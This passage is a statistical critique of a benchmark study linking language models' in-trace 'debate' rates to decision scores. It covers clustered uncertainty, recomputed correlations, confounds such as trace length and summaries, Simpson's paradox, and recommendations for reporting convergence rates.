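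| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,275 | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 469 | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 207 | 1.0% to 6.0% |

These intervals may still be too narrow. *Cognum* reports that environments last from 15 to 200 rounds, so a few long games could supply many of the episodes. The formula understates uncertainty when clusters are that uneven in size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against such simple intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, and there are only 70 environments.

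### Resampling by environment

Anyone with the traces can avoid assuming a value for ρ by resampling whole environments:

1. List each environment with its number of episodes and resolved episodes.
2. Draw 70 environments at random, allowing repeats.
3. Divide the total resolved episodes in the draw by its total episodes.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the rates.

To see why this works, suppose a model has 30 episodes in roulette, 10 in dice, 20 in coin flips and 12 in a dilemma, and only four episodes resolve, all in coin flips. The overall rate is 4 / 72, or 5.6%. A draw with roulette twice and no coin flips gives 0%, while one with coin flips twice, dice and the dilemma gives 8 / 62, or 13%. The rates vary widely because all four resolutions come from one game.

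To compare two models, a researcher runs both in the same environments and records the difference between their results in each one. Miller recommends this pairing because models tend to do badly on the same questions, and pairing removes that shared variation. KALEI's documents are inconsistent about whether models shared environments. *Cognum* describes a random selection for each run, whereas Videnov's study of Perplexity's model describes identical sequences.

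### One run per model

Resampling environments can't reveal anything that shifts a whole run, such as a provider changing the model or its settings, so detecting these shifts requires repeated runs. KALEI's *Benchmark protocol* calls a single run "an anecdote, not data" and recommends at least five. Of the seven models with convergence rates, only Claude Opus 4.6 has five runs, and four models have just one.

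Some gaps in the comparison are too small to interpret even without these problems. Videnov counts Sonnet's convergence rate of 21%, against 19% for Opus, as one of four measurements showing that Sonnet is more disciplined. The published round counts imply about 283 episodes for Sonnet and 395 for Opus, which gives the 2-point difference a 95% interval of about −4 to 8 points. If the counts cover one run each, pooling three similar runs of Sonnet and five of Opus would narrow the interval only to about −1 to 5.

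The 17-point gap between Sonnet and Qwen 3.5 122B is far too large to be explained by this kind of sampling error. It reflects either a real difference in how the models write or a systematic error, such as a phrase list that matches Claude's wording better than Qwen's.

Ranking seven models also involves 21 pairwise comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if the models were all the same. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair and calculates clustered standard errors.

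### Do models that debate more decide worse?

Videnov argues that they do, citing five models' debate rates and their scores on Cognum, KALEI's overall measure of decision quality. The preprint also reports both figures for Qwen 3.5 27B and Perplexity's model but leaves them out of this argument. The project's later web page gives different scores for three models and reverses the order of the two Claude models.

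| Model | Debate rate | Score in the preprint | Score on the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 58.10 | 56.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 55.72 | 57.52 |
| Grok 3 Mini Fast | 12% | 54.92 | not listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 53.52 | 52.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 53% | 52.87 | 52.87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (left out) | 44% | 55.24 | 55.24 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro (left out) | 28% | 50.43 | 50.43 |

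With x as the debate rate and y as the score, the correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Five models, preprint: r = −112.7 / √(1,430.8 × 16.86) ≈ −0.73

Seven models, preprint: r = −124.9 / √(1,933.7 × 35.28) ≈ −0.48

Five models, web page: r = −100.8 / √(1,430.8 × 19.68) ≈ −0.60

Seven models, web page: r = −105.8 / √(1,933.7 × 36.29) ≈ −0.40

The web-page calculations still use Grok's score from the preprint. The preprint's scores are probably better, because they match KALEI's leaderboard. The web page also lists 57.52 for Opus, while an editor's note in KALEI's *I Built the Test. I Scored #1. Here’s What That Means* (2026) lists 55.14 under the earlier scoring.

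Perplexity's model could reasonably be left out, since it often treated the game instructions as an attack, and Videnov warns that its score describes its behaviour without search. Leaving out Qwen 3.5 27B is harder to defend, because it debated in 44% of rounds and still outscored Grok and Gemini, which makes it the clearest counterexample. Its single run can't be the reason, because Grok and Qwen 3.5 122B also have only one. Adding only Qwen 3.5 27B to the original five models gives a correlation of −0.60.

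All four correlations are negative, and the rank correlations support Videnov's claim somewhat more than the ordinary ones do. Among the five listed models, a higher debate rate always goes with a lower score. With all seven, the rank correlation is −0.71, just short of the usual threshold for significance. But the 95% interval for the ordinary correlation runs from about −0.98 to 0.44 with five models and from −0.91 to 0.43 with seven. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.48 would require about 32 models.

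The scores are also unstable. Opus's results on Conflict, one of the ten dimensions in the score, ranged from 49.2 to 75.9 over three runs. Conflict has a weight of 1.1 out of 11.2, so this range moves the overall score by 2.6 points, more than the gap between Opus and Sonnet. According to KALEI's *What's New* (2026), adding Conflict on 11 April 2026 put Sonnet in first place. KALEI's *And Still, I Rise* (2026) reports scores for Qwen 3.5 122B of 49.42 under an early version and 52.87 under the later one, although the model still had only one run.

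### What else differs between the models

Without the two Claude models, the correlation across the remaining five is −0.07 with the preprint's scores and 0.07 with the web page's, so nearly all of the association depends on two models from one laboratory. Videnov (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Sweep* that Anthropic's models held the top four places on the leaderboard. Anthropic's training methods could produce both high scores and little visible debate, without either causing the other.

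The type of text could have a similar effect, because the Claude and Gemini traces were summaries, which can omit debate phrases. Among the four models with fuller reasoning text, the correlation is −0.06, but four models with one run each are very little evidence.

Longer traces have more chances to contain a listed phrase. If 10% of short traces contain one by chance, and another model writes five times as much in the same style, about 41% of its traces will contain one (1 − 0.9⁵), which is close to Qwen 3.5 27B's debate rate of 44%. Videnov doesn't publish trace lengths, so it's unclear how much of the difference length explains. Comparing debates per 1,000 tokens would be fairer.

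General ability may also matter, since a stronger model may choose well without much written argument. But it doesn't explain the difference between the two Claude models, because Videnov describes Opus as ahead of Sonnet on nearly all standard benchmarks.

### When difficulty reverses the result

Difficulty can affect both how much a model debates and how well it decides. Kim and colleagues found that most of the conversational behaviours they measured in DeepSeek-R1 were more common on harder problems. In this invented example, debate helps on easy and hard problems alike:

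| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 720 of 800 right (90%) | 190 of 200 right (95%) |
| Hard problems | 80 of 200 right (40%) | 400 of 800 right (50%) |
| All problems | 800 of 1,000 right (80%) | 590 of 1,000 right (59%) |

Debate raises accuracy by 5 points on easy problems and 10 on hard ones, but overall accuracy is 21 points lower with debate because most of the debates happen on hard problems. If both columns had equal numbers of easy and hard problems, accuracy would be 65% without debate and 72.5% with it. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

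*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found that when people worked on visual puzzles, successful attempts at a given puzzle took longer than failed ones. But people also spent less time on easier puzzles and solved them more often. The two patterns nearly cancelled out, so a simple comparison of successful and failed attempts showed little difference in time.

A correlation between groups can also disappear within them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared models' confidence with how faithful their reasoning was in different languages. The correlation was −0.97 across language averages and −0.01 within languages. Videnov's correlation is also between averages, so it can't show whether a particular model makes worse decisions in the rounds where it debates.

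### Comparing runs of the same problem

Researchers should give every model the same problems, run each problem many times, and compare runs of the same model on the same problem. In a game, they should also save positions and show them to every model. Otherwise, a model that loses early will face different decisions from one that wins, even in the same game.

A suitable model for the analysis is:

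result = average for this model on this problem + β × debate + γ × log(length) + error

Here "debate" is 1 if the trace contains a debate and 0 if it doesn't, so β is the difference associated with debating between traces of equal length. The direct evidence about β comes from problems where a model debates in some runs but not others.

*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) ranks traces by length within each problem, because sorting traces from all problems into common length groups would fill the short group mostly with easy problems. The same length adjustment may not work for every model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% in the longest tenth of its traces, while accuracy hardly varied with length for QwQ and Qwen3. Debating also makes a trace longer, so controlling for length can remove part of debate's effect.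 Researchers should report β with and without the control.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues used a similar design, with ten models and 16 traces per question. They subtracted each question's average before comparing traces. For most models, traces with a larger share of text checking or restating earlier work were less often right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics. They warn that differences in style bias comparisons across models, and recommend looking for patterns within each model that then recur in others.

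Wang similarly found that, controlling for puzzle, model and trace length, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" or "hmm", per 1,000 characters than right ones. These findings support Videnov's suspicion better than the seven-model correlation does, but they concern questions with checkable answers, and a model may hedge because an attempt is already failing. Feng and colleagues also tested for a causal effect by removing failed lines of reasoning from incorrect traces, which substantially improved accuracy. This suggests that abandoned attempts can reduce accuracy, but a debate that weighs two bets doesn't necessarily contain an abandoned attempt.

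### What a report of a convergence rate should state

- The numbers of episodes, traces, decisions, environments and runs, and which of them is the denominator.
- The exact model version, whether the text is a full trace or a summary, and how many traces the token limit cut off.
- The complete rule for finding debates and resolutions, with its precision and recall for each model.
- The rate for each run, and an interval that treats whole environments or prompts as the units.
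- The length of the traces and the difficulty of the problems, with results for problems that all the models faced.
- Every model tested, with a reason for each one left out of a comparison.
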